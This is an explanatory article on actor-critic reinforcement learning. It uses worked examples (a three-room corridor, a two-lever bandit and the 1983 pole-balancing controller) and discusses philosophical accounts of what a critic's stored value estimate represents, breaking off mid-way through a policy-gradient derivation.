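# What the critic stores in actor-critic agents, and how its estimate of expected reward guides action

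## Reward, value, actor and critic

Reinforcement learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which a program learns to act by trial and error. After each step the program receives a number, the reward, and training adjusts the program to increase the total reward. An actor-critic agent is a reinforcement learner with two learned parts. The actor chooses actions, and the critic estimates how much reward will follow. These estimates help shape the actor's choices. Engineers have used actor-critic methods to balance poles, control robots and train language models, and neuroscientists have used them to model learning in animal brains.

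### A corridor with three rooms

The basic terms are easiest to learn on a task small enough to solve by hand. In this one, three rooms stand in a row, with an exit at each end. At every step the agent moves one place left or right. Leaving by the right-hand exit gives a reward of 1, and every other move, including leaving by the left-hand exit, gives 0. Either exit ends the run. Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a corridor of the same shape as a worked example.

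The state is the agent's present situation, which here is the room it occupies. The environment is everything outside the agent: the rooms, the exits, and the rules that fix where each move leads. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and the actor is the part of the agent that holds the policy. In the corridor, one policy is to go right every time, and another is to choose each move by tossing a fair coin.

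The return is the total of the rewards that the agent actually receives from some point onward in one run. Usually later rewards count for less. A discount factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, sets how much less:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward of the next step, r₂ the reward of the step after it, and so on. With γ = 0.9, an agent that walks straight from room 1 to the right-hand exit collects its reward on the third step, for a return of 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.81. Discounting keeps the total finite in tasks that never end, and it favours short routes. Murphy also reads it as an assumption about survival, with a chance of 1 − γ that the task will stop at the next step.

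The designer chooses γ, and extreme values work badly in the corridor. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts, so room 2 has a value of zero however the agent moves. At γ = 1 delay doesn't reduce the value of a reward, so an agent in room 2 can step left first without lowering its return, as long as it heads right from then on. The numbers from here on use γ = 0.9.

### Values worked out by hand

The state value V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows a given policy. "Expected" has its statistical sense, an average over everything that chance could bring, with likelier outcomes counting for more. The action value Q(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. The advantage is the difference between them:

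A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

A positive advantage means that the action is better than the policy's average in that state.

A return is the next reward plus the discounted return from the next state, so the same rule holds for values. This rule, the Bellman equation, lets us calculate values backwards from the exit. Under the policy of always going right, room 3 has value 1, room 2 has value 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and room 1 has value 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

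Under the coin-tossing policy, half the tosses in room 1 end the run with no reward and half lead to room 2, so V(1) = 0.5 × 0.9 × V(2) = 0.45 V(2). In room 3, half the tosses earn the reward and half lead back to room 2, so V(3) = 0.5 + 0.45 V(2). From room 2, the agent is equally likely to move to room 1 or room 3, so V(2) = 0.45 V(1) + 0.45 V(3). Substituting the first two equations into the third gives V(2) = 0.225 + 0.405 V(2), so V(2) ≈ 0.38.

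| | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always right:** V | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Q of going left | 0 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Q of going right | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| **Coin toss:** V | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| Q of going left | 0 | 0.15 | 0.34 |
| Q of going right | 0.34 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

For the coin-tosser in room 2, going right has an advantage of about +0.22 and going left an advantage of about −0.22.

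The phrase "expected reward" is ambiguous. It can mean the average reward of the next step alone, which in room 2 of the corridor is 0 whichever way the agent goes. It can also mean the expected return, which in room 2 is 0.90 or 0.38 depending on the policy. The two are equal when the task ends after a single action, or when γ is 0. A critic usually estimates the expected return.

### How the critic learns

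The values in the table are true values, calculated from the rules of the corridor and the policy. An agent that does not know the rules cannot calculate them, so its critic has to estimate them from experience.

One way to estimate a state's value is to run the policy many times from that state and average the returns, which gives a Monte Carlo estimate. It needs many runs because individual returns vary widely. Half of the coin-tosser's runs from room 2 finish at the empty exit with a return of 0. The rest return 0.9, 0.73, 0.59 or less, depending on how long the agent wandered. The true value is the average over all possible runs, and no single run returns exactly that amount.

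Temporal-difference (TD) learning does not wait for the run to end. After each step it compares the critic's estimate for the state just left with the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the state just entered. The difference is the TD error, usually written δ (delta):

δ = r + γV(next state) − V(present state)

The critic then moves its estimate a fraction α (alpha, the learning rate) of the way:

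new V(present state) = old V(present state) + αδ

Here V is the critic's estimate, which may be wrong. Suppose every estimate starts at 0, α is 0.5, and the agent always goes right from room 1. On the first run, nothing changes until the last step, where δ = 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 and the estimate for room 3 rises to 0.5. (An exit has value 0, since no reward can follow it.) On the second run, the step from room 2 to room 3 brings no reward, but room 3 now has an estimate of 0.5, so δ = 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45 and the estimate for room 2 rises from 0 to 0.225. On the third run, the estimate for room 1 begins to rise too. Murphy traces the same backward spread for action values with a learning rate of 1, at which the values for rooms 3, 2 and 1 reach 1, 0.9 and 0.81 in three successive runs.

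The target for room 2 on that second run depended on the critic's estimate for room 3, which was still only half the true value. Training on the critic's estimates of later states instead of full returns is called bootstrapping. According to Liu's Stanford course notes, *Actor-Critic Methods*, full returns are noisy but not biased by the critic, while TD targets are less noisy but include the critic's errors. A small TD error therefore doesn't prove that the critic's estimates are accurate. On the first step of the first run, for example, δ was 0 even though the estimates for rooms 1 and 2 were too low by 0.81 and 0.90.

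The corridor's critic can be a table with one number per room. Large tasks have too many states for a table, so the critic is usually a neural network that computes an estimate from a description of the state. The network stores connection strengths that are shared across all states, so an update for one state shifts the estimates for others. Murphy notes that TD learning with a table converges on the correct values under suitable conditions, but may diverge with a network.

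### From the critic to the actor

The simplest way to train an actor is without a critic. The agent acts, observes the return, and makes the actions it took more probable in proportion to that return. This works poorly when the return depends heavily on luck. Suppose the coin-tosser in room 2 steps left into room 1, then tosses "right" three times and collects the reward. The return is 0.73, so the update makes the step left more probable, even though that step was a mistake.

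To reduce this noise, designers often subtract a baseline from the return before they update the actor. A common choice is the critic's estimate of the state value. Subtracting 0.38 leaves 0.35, so the bad step still gets credit, but less of it. A TD error works better here. If the critic's estimates are accurate, the step from room 2 to room 1 gives δ = 0 + 0.9 × 0.17 − 0.38, or about −0.22, which is the advantage of going left. The actor makes that step less probable, and the lucky tosses that came later don't affect the update. In Liu's terms, the critic replaces the return that happened once with the return to expect on average.

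The benefit depends on the critic's accuracy. If the critic had wrongly assigned room 1 a value of 0.9, the same step would have produced δ = 0.81 − 0.38 = +0.43, and the actor would have learned to walk away from the reward.

### What the true value depends on

The true value of room 2 depends on the environment, the reward and the policy. If the door from room 2 to room 3 jams half the time, so that the agent loses a step and has to try again, the value of room 2 under the always-right policy falls from 0.90 to about 0.82. If the prize doubles, every value doubles. The discount counts as part of the reward here, because it determines how rewards add up. With the same rooms and prize, room 2 is worth 0.90 to an agent that always goes right and 0.38 to one that chooses each move by coin toss.

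Because values depend on the policy, and an actor-critic agent's policy changes throughout training, the critic's estimates can become outdated. Suppose the critic has learned the coin-tosser's values perfectly and stores 0.38 for room 2. The actor, trained on those values, then learns to go right every time. The true value of room 2 is now 0.90, although the corridor has not changed, and the critic's estimate remains wrong until further updates correct it.

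For the same reason, a low estimate need not be a mistake. The optimal value of room 2, which is the best that any policy can achieve from there, is 0.90. A critic that stores 0.38 for a coin-tossing actor is still correct if it is estimating the value of the policy in use. Some methods estimate the optimal value instead. Q-learning, for instance, computes its targets as if the agent would take the action with the highest estimated value at the next step, even if the agent actually takes a different one. Whether an estimate is accurate therefore depends on which of these values it is an estimate of.

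### Maps and assembly instructions

To call a critic's number right or wrong is to treat it as a representation. In the sense that matters here, a representation is an internal state that stands for something and that the system uses because it does. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, describes mental representations as physical things with meaning, and compares them to ink marks on paper or to the cogs in Charles Babbage's mechanical calculator, which stood for numbers. Use by the system is part of the definition. The rings of a tree carry information about its age, but, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out, nothing in the tree reads them. (Philosophers dispute exactly what kind of use is enough.)

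Content is what a representation is about. In Shea's example, the content of a thought about dinner might be that each person needs 150 grams of pasta. Part of a street map's content is that the bridge is north of the church. The map's paper and ink are its vehicle, the physical thing that carries the content. Someone can study a vehicle closely without learning what it stands for. In the corridor agent, the vehicle is a number in memory. Its content, if it has one, might be the expected return from room 2 under the current policy.

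A correctness condition is what must be true for a representation to be correct. The map is right about the bridge if the bridge is north of the church. If a flood carries the bridge away, the map becomes wrong even though the map itself has not changed, much as the stored 0.38 became wrong when the actor changed. Any account of representation has to allow for such errors, so a state cannot simply represent whatever caused it.

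Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, distinguishes descriptive from directive content. Descriptive content, such as that of maps and compass needles, concerns how things are and can be true or false. Directive content, such as that of blueprints and furniture assembly instructions, concerns what to do, so it can be carried out or not but can't be true or false. For example, an instruction to screw a shelf on upside down is bad advice, but it is not false.

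The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated the difference with two lists (recounted in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy). A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the detective's list doesn't match the basket, the detective corrects the list, but if the shopper's list doesn't match, the shopper has to change what is in the basket. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, doubt that it can explain what separates beliefs from desires, but the example is still useful because it shows that two lists might contain the same words and differ only in how they are used. The same is true of a number in an agent's memory. The figure 0.9 attached to room 2 could be a forecast of return or something more like an instruction to head for room 2, depending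 on how the agent uses it.

We can therefore ask of any actor-critic agent, whether a program or an animal, what it stores, how the stored quantity affects action, and what we could check that quantity against. For the corridor, we can calculate the correct value with a few lines of algebra. In most other tasks nobody can do the algebra, and the nearest substitute is a Monte Carlo estimate, which requires returning the agent to the same state many times with its policy held fixed.

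## When a stored average represents expected reward

An agent has two levers to choose from. The left lever gives a reward of 1 on 70% of pulls, in no predictable order, and nothing on the rest. The right lever gives a reward of 0.4 every time. Each run ends after one pull, so the return is just the reward from that pull. The agent stores one number for each lever and pulls the lever with the higher number. After each pull, it moves that lever's number a tenth of the way towards the reward it received.

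These stored numbers are estimates of action values, and a Monte Carlo estimate for each lever would show how accurate they are.

### How the number approaches 0.7

Suppose the left lever's number starts at 0.5 and, for now, the agent pulls only that lever. A win gives an error of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and adding a tenth of that raises the number to 0.55. A loss would have lowered it to 0.45. This error is the TD error from the corridor without the term for the next state. Over two wins, a loss and another win, the number goes from 0.5 to 0.55, 0.595, 0.536 and then 0.582.

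The number drifts upwards at first because wins are commoner than losses. As it rises, each win adds less and each loss takes away more:

| Stored number | Change after a win | Change after a loss | Average change per pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.05 | −0.05 | +0.02 |
| 0.7 | +0.03 | −0.07 | 0 |
| 0.8 | +0.02 | −0.08 | −0.01 |

The two effects balance only at 0.7. Averaged over many agents, the number after n pulls is 0.7 − 0.2 × 0.9ⁿ, which is 0.63 after ten pulls and 0.68 after twenty. A single agent's number keeps fluctuating because the latest payoff always has a weight of 0.1, the one before it 0.09, and so on, so a run of good or bad luck can move it away from 0.7. In the long run, it is typically about 0.1 away. A lower learning rate would reduce these fluctuations but also slow learning.

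The agent stores 0.7 for the left lever because it needs the average reward to collect as much reward as possible, even though no single pull gives 0.7. Storing 1 would correctly predict the reward on 70% of pulls, but the update rule doesn't settle there, and an agent that stored 1 would choose badly. If offered a third lever that always gave 0.8, it would stay with the left lever and receive 0.1 less reward per pull on average.

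The figure 0.7 also has to be about the left lever, and it is, because the agent looks it up when it considers pulling left and changes it only after pulling left.

### What the prediction error represents

The philosopher Nicholas Shea analyses a learner of this kind in *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational* (*Noûs*, 2014). His argument starts from the stored number, which represents the average reward an action will deliver. This number is a first-order representation, meaning it is about the world and not about another representation.

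Shea then turns to the prediction error, which the agent computes from the stored number and the payoff it has just received, and uses to revise that number. He gives the error two contents. Its indicative content (his term at the time for descriptive content) is that the represented average differs from the current feedback by a certain amount. Its imperative, or directive, content is to revise the stored number up or down in proportion. After the first win, the indicative content is that the feedback exceeds the represented average by 0.5, and the imperative content is to raise the number accordingly. Philosophers call a representation with both kinds of content a pushmi-pullyu, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories.

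The last step is a criterion for metarepresentation, which is the representation of a representation as having a certain content. On Shea's criterion, a state is a metarepresentation if its correctness condition or satisfaction condition concerns the content of another representation, not merely the representation itself. In a summary of the paper, the blog Common Currencies gives the example of a price tag. The remark that the price is lower than last week's concerns the tag's content, while the remark that a dot-matrix printer produced the tag concerns only the tag itself. The prediction error meets the criterion because one of the two amounts it compares is the amount of reward that the stored number represents.

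The claim is only that the error has a correctness condition that involves the content of another state. This can be true even if the agent has no concept of representation, or any concepts at all.

A single error doesn't show that the stored estimate is wrong. Even when the estimate is exactly 0.7, the true expected reward, a win produces an error of +0.3 and a loss an error of −0.7, so either update moves the estimate away from the correct value. The error's indicative content is still true, because the estimate and the payoff do differ. But only the average of many errors is evidence of whether the estimate is wrong.

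### Can the error be explained more simply?

The conclusion may seem too strong for such a simple mechanism. Shea notes that there is good evidence that dolphins and some primates represent some of their own psychological states, but that it is highly controversial whether any other species does. If the argument is sound, a program of a few lines has a rudimentary form of the same ability. Shea therefore considers how one might deflate the metarepresentational reading, and discusses what Joëlle Proust and Peter Carruthers say about metacognitive feelings, such as a feeling of uncertainty. A deflationary account of that feeling might hold that it steers an animal away from a difficult choice without representing any of the animal's other states as unreliable. One could give similar deflationary accounts of the lever example.

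One is to do without the error. The same update can be written as

new number = 0.9 × old number + 0.1 × payoff

and a program that uses this formula produces exactly the same numbers without ever computing a difference. That is correct, and it limits the claim. Two agents might behave identically, pull for pull, while only one of them contains a metarepresentation, so we have to look inside to find out which. For animals, the case rests largely on dopamine neurons, whose firing rises after an unexpected reward and falls when an expected one fails to arrive.

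The error measures how far a reward is from the stored number, so it doesn't represent a fact about the lever alone, such as "this pull gave more reward than the lever usually gives". A win produces an error of 0.5 when the stored number is 0.5 and an error of 0.3 when it is 0.7, although the lever is the same in both cases. If the error measured the distance from the lever's real average of 0.7, it would average zero from the start, and the stored number would have no tendency to rise from 0.5. The stored number rises because the errors average +0.2 when it is 0.2 too low.

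The error depends on the number the agent has stored, whether or not that number reflects the lever's past payoffs. The starting value of 0.5 did not come from any payoff, and if someone resets the number to 0.2 in mid-session, the next error changes although the lever's history stays the same. Both cases count against a possible defense of the simpler reading, that the error compares the payoff with the lever's past payoffs, which are also facts about the world. Because the error depends on the stored number, the agent can use it to correct that number when it is wrong.

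A more radical objection is that the error is an internal evaluation that adjusts the system and doesn't represent anything. The arithmetic doesn't rule this out, so we need a general account of what gives an internal state its content to answer it.

### Correlation, function and misrepresentation

In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea offers an account of representation for simple systems, setting aside conscious states and ordinary beliefs and desires. The account relies mainly on correlation and function.

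An internal state carries information about a condition if the state makes the condition more or less probable. For example, a high number for the left lever makes it more probable that the lever pays well. The agent can exploit such a correlation only if the correlation holds for a single underlying reason that extends to new cases. Here that reason is the update rule. If the lever's payoff rate fell to 0.2, a number near 0.2 would carry information in the same way as 0.7 does now, even if the agent had never stored a number that low.

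The stored number correlates with many things, so correlation alone can't settle what it represents. For example, the agent pulls the lever with the higher number more often, so the number also correlates with the wear on the lever's hinge. Shea narrows the candidates by asking what the system's function is. In his account, a system's task functions are outcomes that it produces robustly, across a range of circumstances, and that have a suitable history. Evolution or learning may have stabilised the outcome, it may have helped the organism survive, or someone may have designed the system to produce it. The lever agent's task function is to collect reward.

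A correlation then fixes content if it directly explains how the system performs its function. The hinge fails this test. The lever's recent wins come closer, since the number correlates with them very strongly, but they help explain the agent's success only because they indicate what the lever pays on average. The number's correlation with that average explains the success directly. Shea treats a familiar example from the philosophy of mind in the same way. Certain cells in a frog's retina respond to small dark things, but the response helped frogs survive because those things tended to be nutritious flying objects, so the cells represent nutritious flying objects.

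On this account the stored number can be false. Suppose the left lever's number is 0.7 and the lever then loses six times in a row, which has a chance of about 1 in 1,400 in any given six pulls. Its number falls to 0.37. The right lever's number is 0.4, and the agent always pulls the lever with the higher number, so it switches to the right lever and never returns. From then on it averages 0.4 per pull instead of 0.7. The false low estimate explains the loss, which fits Shea's expectation that correct representations help to explain success and incorrect ones help to explain failure.

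An agent can estimate reward accurately and still fail to get it, or choose well despite a wrong estimate. An agent with a correct estimate of 0.7 loses on three pulls in ten. An agent that wrongly stores 0.45 for the left lever still makes the best choice, since 0.45 is higher than the right lever's 0.4. Some false estimates are even useful. If both estimates start at 1, far above either average, each pull of the right lever lowers its estimate until the agent tries the left. If both start at 0 and the agent happens to pull the right lever first, that lever's estimate rises to 0.04 and the agent never tries the left. Shea allows for misrepresentation that serves a purpose, as when evolution or learning tunes an animal to give many false alarms because missing a danger would be too harmful.

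Inaccuracy also comes in degrees. The simplest measure is the distance between the stored number and the true average. This distance is 0.2 at the start. For systems that represent probabilities, Shea uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. It applies here too, because the left lever gives a reward of either 1 or 0, so its average reward equals its chance of giving a reward. The divergence is about 0.12 bits when the stored number is 0.5 and zero when it is 0.7.

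A lever has a definite average reward. It is less clear whether a comparable fact exists for everything that people and animals value, and de Font Reaulx leaves the question open in slides on reward and value.

### An agent that stores only preferences

A different agent can learn the same task without estimating what either lever pays. It stores a preference for each lever, written h, and turns the two preferences into probabilities:

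probability of left = e^h(left) / (e^h(left) + e^h(right))

This agent is an actor without a critic. When its preferences for the two levers are equal, it pulls each with probability one half, and a higher preference makes a lever more likely. After each pull, the agent raises the preference for the lever it pulled by 0.1 × payoff × (1 − the probability of that lever), and lowers the other preference by the same amount. If both preferences start at zero, a win on the left lever raises the left preference to 0.05 and lowers the right one to −0.05. A loss leaves both preferences unchanged.

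On average, it also comes to favour the left lever. But adding 10 to both preferences leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies both the top and the bottom of the fraction by e¹⁰. Later updates are also unchanged, since they depend only on the payoffs and the probabilities. The agent therefore behaves as before, so neither preference stores an absolute amount of reward.

The agent with stored values responds differently. Adding 10 to 0.7 and 0.4 gives 10.7 for the left lever and 10.4 for the right, so the agent still chooses left next. A win then produces an error of 1 − 10.7 = −9.7, which lowers the left value to 9.73, and the agent chooses right on the following pull. The addition affects choices only after the agent has compared a stored value with a payoff, so we couldn't tell the two agents apart from a single choice.

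The gap between the two preferences reflects the length of training as well as the levers, so it doesn't measure how much better the left lever is either. For any given pair of probabilities, the average push on the preferences depends only on the difference of 0.3 between the levers' average rewards, so it would be the same if those averages were 0.5 and 0.2 instead of 0.7 and 0.4. But the gap doesn't settle at 0.3 or any other figure. On average it keeps widening, more and more slowly, for as long as training lasts.

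A stored number can therefore be wrong about an amount of reward only if the agent uses it as an amount of reward. The agent with stored values does this when it compares the number with a payoff. The agent with preferences never does, so a preference of 3 for a lever that pays 0.7 isn't an overestimate.

Shea, replying to critics of the book, says that systems which learn a policy directly also have representations, because they too compute over internal states in order to perform a function. A preference is most naturally read as a directive, such as "pull left", whose strength determines how often the agent follows it rather than the alternative. A strong preference for the right-hand lever would then be a bad instruction, but not a false one. Preferences might also have a modest descriptive content. The preference for the better lever tends to be the higher of the two, and nothing else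 in the agent carries that information, so the pair of preferences might represent which lever gives more reward. If so, the agent could be wrong about the order of the levers, but still not about how much reward either one gives.

A system can learn from reward and choose well without storing how much reward to expect, as the preference agent does. *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* (Aronowitz, 2024) describes a different, straightforward answer to where values reside in thought, which is that we make decisions using explicit value representations.

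### Buckner's alternative: content from future corrections

Shea bases his account on the history that gave a system its function. Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, focuses instead on where learning is taking a representation. He mainly criticises an older theory by the philosopher Fred Dretske, in which a state represents whatever it indicated when learning put it in control of behaviour. If "indicated" means perfect correlation, the theory is unrealistic, because learners make mistakes while they are learning. The lever agent's number, for example, started at 0.5 and took many pulls to get near 0.7. If a looser correlation is enough, too many contents qualify. A state that guides a bird's pecking might correlate to some degree with flies, prey and small dark moving specks.

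Buckner's solution is to define a representation's content by the agent's own corrections. The content is the property in the environment that error-correction is systematically likely to make the representation indicate better, if the agent revises it at all. Suppose an animal mistakes a plastic decoy for a duck. It expects quacking and feathers, doesn't find them, and revises how it recognises ducks, perhaps by giving more weight to quacking. If such revisions tend over time to make the representation a better indicator of ducks, it represents ducks, even while the animal still falls for decoys.

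Buckner argues that this is neither circular nor a case of the future acting on the present, because the animal detects each error by comparing its present predictions with its present inputs. It needs no information about where the revisions will end. The lever agent, for example, computes 1 − 0.5 without access to the figure 0.7, and the figure it approaches depends on the lever.

Buckner designed his account for more complex learners than the lever agent. He assigns contents to whole animals and to fairly flexible kinds of learning, and contrasts this with Shea's treatment of reward prediction errors, which assigns contents to components. He also observes that psychologists who study animals rarely describe simple conditioning in terms of representation. Still, the lever agent computes its own errors and uses them to revise its estimates, so we can see what the definition implies for it.

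Buckner's and Shea's accounts agree when the payoff is steady. Revision makes the left lever's number a better indicator of the lever's average payoff, so on both accounts the number represents that average. The accounts also agree that preferences do not represent amounts of reward, because revision does not bring them closer to any such amount.

Even a correct estimate of a random payoff produces an error on every pull, however, so one of Buckner's supporting claims does not apply to the levers. He says that there would be no prediction error if an organism's representations already indicated their contents, which may be true of ducks and quacking. The definition still applies to the levers because it concerns what revision makes systematically likely, but misrepresentation there appears only in the average of many errors, which this agent never calculates.

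### When the payoff changes

Suppose the left lever's average payoff drops overnight from 0.7 to 0.2 while the stored number remains at 0.7. On both accounts, the number is immediately false. For Shea, this is because the number is still supposed to track the lever's average, which has changed. For Buckner, it is because revisions would now move the number towards 0.2. After about nine pulls on average, the number falls below 0.4 and the agent switches to the right lever. The left lever's number then stays just under 0.4, roughly double the true figure, and the agent never corrects it. Buckner's definition still applies, because it depends on where revision would lead if it took place. The error is harmless because the right lever is in fact better.

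If the payoff changes repeatedly, what the stored number represents depends partly on the learning rate. Suppose the left lever's average payoff alternates between 0.7 and 0.2 every thousand pulls, and the agent keeps pulling it. With a learning rate of 0.1, the number follows each change within a few dozen pulls and tracks the current average. With a rate of 0.0001, it hardly reacts to any single change and eventually stays close to the long-run average of 0.45. While the lever is paying 0.7 on average, a stored 0.45 is too low as an estimate of the current average but correct as an estimate of the long-run one. Buckner's account favours reading the slow learner's number as an estimate of the long-run average, because the revisions lead there. Shea's account can favour this reading too, because the number correlates with the long-run average and hardly at all with the current one.

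The accounts differ over how the agent's past and future bear on what its stored numbers represent. Suppose an exact copy of the agent formed by accident, with 0.5 stored for each lever. On Buckner's account, these numbers can have content before the first pull, because the copy can already correct them. On Shea's, they have none until the copy has had some feedback, since nobody designed it and it has no history that could give it a function. Shea rejects functions that depend on future benefits, partly because almost anything might be beneficial in some circumstances, and partly because a future benefit can't explain why a system acts as it does now. The second objection has less force against Buckner, because the errors he appeals to affect the agent in the present. The first still applies to some extent, since where revision leads depends on which future pulls we count as part of the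 environment.

Suppose an agent with a normal history has its learning switched off when the left number is 0.7, and the lever's average payoff then falls to 0.2. On Shea's account, the number keeps the content its history gave it, which is now false. The case is harder for Buckner's account, because the agent will make no further revisions. He could appeal to the revisions it would make if its learning were still on, but the agent can no longer detect or correct anything. It also no longer compares stored numbers with payoffs, so adding 10 to both numbers wouldn't change its behaviour, just as with the preferences. The only remaining reason to count 0.7 as an estimate of reward is the way the agent acquired it.

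## How the critic trained the actor in the 1983 pole-balancing controller

Many actor-critic agents choose actions without using their stored values, unlike the lever agent, which reads them before every pull. *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems* (Barto, Sutton and Anderson, 1983) describes an early example, a program that learned to balance a pole on a moving cart. Its critic estimated how soon the pole would fall. The actor learned from these estimates but did not use them to choose its pushes.

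### The cart, the pole and the boxes

A hinge joins the foot of the pole to a cart that runs along a short, straight track. At every step the controller pushes the cart left or right with a fixed force. It cannot push gently or skip a push, so the pole never stays upright for long without correction. A trial ends when the pole tips too far or the cart reaches the end of the track. Selfridge, Sutton and Barto, in *Training and Tracking in Robotics* (1985), used the same learning system to balance a simulated one-metre pole on a 4.8-metre track, with fifty pushes a second.

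The controller receives four measurements: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. It divides the angle into six ranges and each of the others into three, which makes 3 × 3 × 6 × 3 = 162 combinations, or boxes. *Q-learning with Look-up Table and Recurrent Neural Networks as a Controller* uses a version of this scheme in which one range of angles runs from 1 to 6 degrees. A pole leaning by 2 degrees and one leaning by 5 degrees therefore fall into the same box if the other measurements match, and the controller treats them alike.

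The reward is −1 at failure and 0 on every other step, so it is hard to tell which push caused the failure. The mistake may have come long before, and the last few pushes may have been the best ones available.

Donald Michie and R. A. Chambers had tackled this task in 1968 with a program called BOXES. Politis and Licata (1983), in *Study on Extremizing Adaptive Systems and Applications to Synthetic Aperture Radars*, explain how it worked. Each box held an instruction to push left or right, and a clock measured the time from the cart's entry into the box until failure. The program compared these times for the two pushes and kept the instruction with the longer time. Much like the lever agent, BOXES kept a record for each action and used it to choose. But it learned only when the pole fell, so it learned less often as it improved.

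### One number for the actor and one for the critic

Barto and colleagues replaced this record with two sets of numbers. Their actor, which they called the associative search element, has one weight w for each box. It adds random noise to the weight of the current box and pushes right if the result is zero or more, and left otherwise. It almost always pushes right when the weight is large and positive, and is equally likely to push either way when the weight is zero.

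The critic, called the adaptive critic element, also stores one number, v, for each box, which estimates the box's state value. Since the only reward is −1 at failure, this value depends on how soon failure will come. With γ = 0.9, it is −1 if the pole will fall on the next step, −0.66 if on the fifth and −0.14 if on the twentieth. A value near 0 means the pole should stay up for a long time.

After each step, the controller computes the TD error from the reward and the critic's estimates for the old and new boxes:

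| Step | TD error |
|---|---|
| From a box with v = −0.2 to one with v = −0.6 | 0 + 0.9 × (−0.6) + 0.2 = −0.34 |
| From a box with v = −0.6 to one with v = −0.2 | 0 + 0.9 × (−0.2) + 0.6 = +0.42 |
| No change of box, v = −0.6 | 0 + 0.9 × (−0.6) + 0.6 = +0.06 |
| Failure from a box with v = −0.6 | −1 + 0 + 0.6 = −0.40 |

The reward on the first three steps is 0, so without a critic the actor would learn nothing from them. The critic lets the actor learn from every step, making it less likely to repeat a push that led towards danger and more likely to repeat one that led to a recovery.

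The same error trains both the critic and the actor. The critic adjusts v for the boxes that the cart has recently visited. The actor adjusts w for those boxes too, but the change also depends on the direction of the push. After a push to the right, a positive error raises the weight and a negative one lowers it; after a push to the left, the signs are reversed. Each box keeps a fading trace of recent pushes, so an error also changes the weights for pushes made a few steps earlier, though by less. Barto (1995) explains in *Adaptive Critics and the Basal Ganglia*, which relates the scheme to dopamine neurons, that the actor can learn long-term goals from immediate feedback because the critic's predictions already take later rewards into account.

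The critic stores one value, v, for each box, with no separate values for the two pushes, so a v of −0.3 for the present box does not show whether left or right is better. To choose a push using the critic's values, the controller would have to predict which box each push leads to, but Politis and Licata list as one of the task's basic assumptions that the controller does not know the cart's dynamics.

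The critic affects the actor's pushes indirectly, through the TD error. Subtracting 10 from each of the critic's 162 numbers would not change the probability that the next push goes right, because the actor's rule contains only w and the noise. But if γ is 0.9, the subtraction would raise the next TD error by 10 − 9 = 1, or by the full 10 if the pole falls, because the value after failure stays fixed at 0. After a fall, the actor would therefore learn to repeat the pushes that led to it.

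### How much the critic helped

Rosen, Goodwin and Vidal, in *Learning by State Recurrence Detection* (1987), ran the actor with and without the critic in simulated trials of up to 500,000 steps. The table compares their results with earlier ones.

| Controller | Trials of practice | Steps before failure | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOXES, Michie and Chambers | 600 | 72,000 | Rosen and colleagues |
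| BOXES, simulated by Barto | about 100 | 4,000 on average | Politis and Licata |
| Actor and critic, 1983 | under 100 | over 60,000 | Rosen and colleagues |
| Actor alone, rerun | 100 | 1,578 on average | Rosen and colleagues |
| Actor and critic, rerun | 100 | 131,297 on average | Rosen and colleagues |

At fifty steps a second, the actor alone kept the pole up for about half a minute, and the actor with a critic for about 44 minutes. Each average in the rerun comes from only ten runs, and a single run that reached the limit would add 50,000 steps to it, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

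Rosen and colleagues also tried providing feedback between failures without a critic. They rewarded the actor whenever the cart returned to a box it had visited earlier in the trial, with more reward for a quicker return. This actor averaged over 400,000 steps. The rule depends on repeated returns being a form of success, as they are in balancing. It would work poorly in the corridor, where an agent that keeps returning to the same room never reaches the exit.

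Politis and Licata, who wrote their own simulation, also found an error in the original Massachusetts code. Once they corrected it, the pole reached its limit within a single step, and the controller could not learn. They lengthened the pole from 0.25 to 10 metres, which slowed its fall, and the controller then learned to balance it. In a typical run it passed 10,000 steps on the 28th trial. The exact figures from 1983 may therefore be unreliable, but the method works. Jervis and Fallside (1992) later showed in *Pole Balancing on a Real Rig Using a Reinforcement Learning Controller* that a controller using it could also improve at balancing a physical pole.

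### The policy gradient

The 1983 learning rules were inspired by A. Harry Klopf's hypothesis that a neuron adapts so that it receives more of some inputs and fewer of others. Later researchers derived rules for the actor from the expected return, J, which training is supposed to increase. The policy gradient consists of the rates at which J changes with each adjustable number θ (theta) in the actor. Changing every θ slightly in the direction that increases J improves the policy.

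In a task that ends after one action, J is the average of the action values, weighted by the probability π(a) of each action:

J = Σ π(a) Q(a)

Only the probabilities depend on θ, so

∂J/∂θ = Σ Q(a) ∂π(a)/∂θ

The agent can't calculate this sum directly, because it takes only one action at a time. But the slope of a probability equals the probability times the slope of its logarithm, so we can rewrite the sum as

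∂J/∂θ = Σ π(a) × Q(a) × ∂ln π(a)/∂θ

This is an average over the actions the agent takes. The agent can therefore act, observe the return, and change θ in proportion to the return times the slope of ln π(a). Any one update may be far off, but the average update is the gradient. Ronald Williams introduced this method, which is called REINFORCE.

In a longer task, θ affects the value of a state in two ways. It changes the probabilities of the actions there, and it changes the action values, because the same actor will make the later choices. The second effect is just the discounted effect of θ on the value of the next state, since the environment and the rewards do not depend on θ. We can split that effect in two in the same way, and so on for each later state. What remains is a sum of effects of the first kind:

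∂J/∂θ = Σ d(s) Σ Q(s,a) ∂π(a|s)/∂θ

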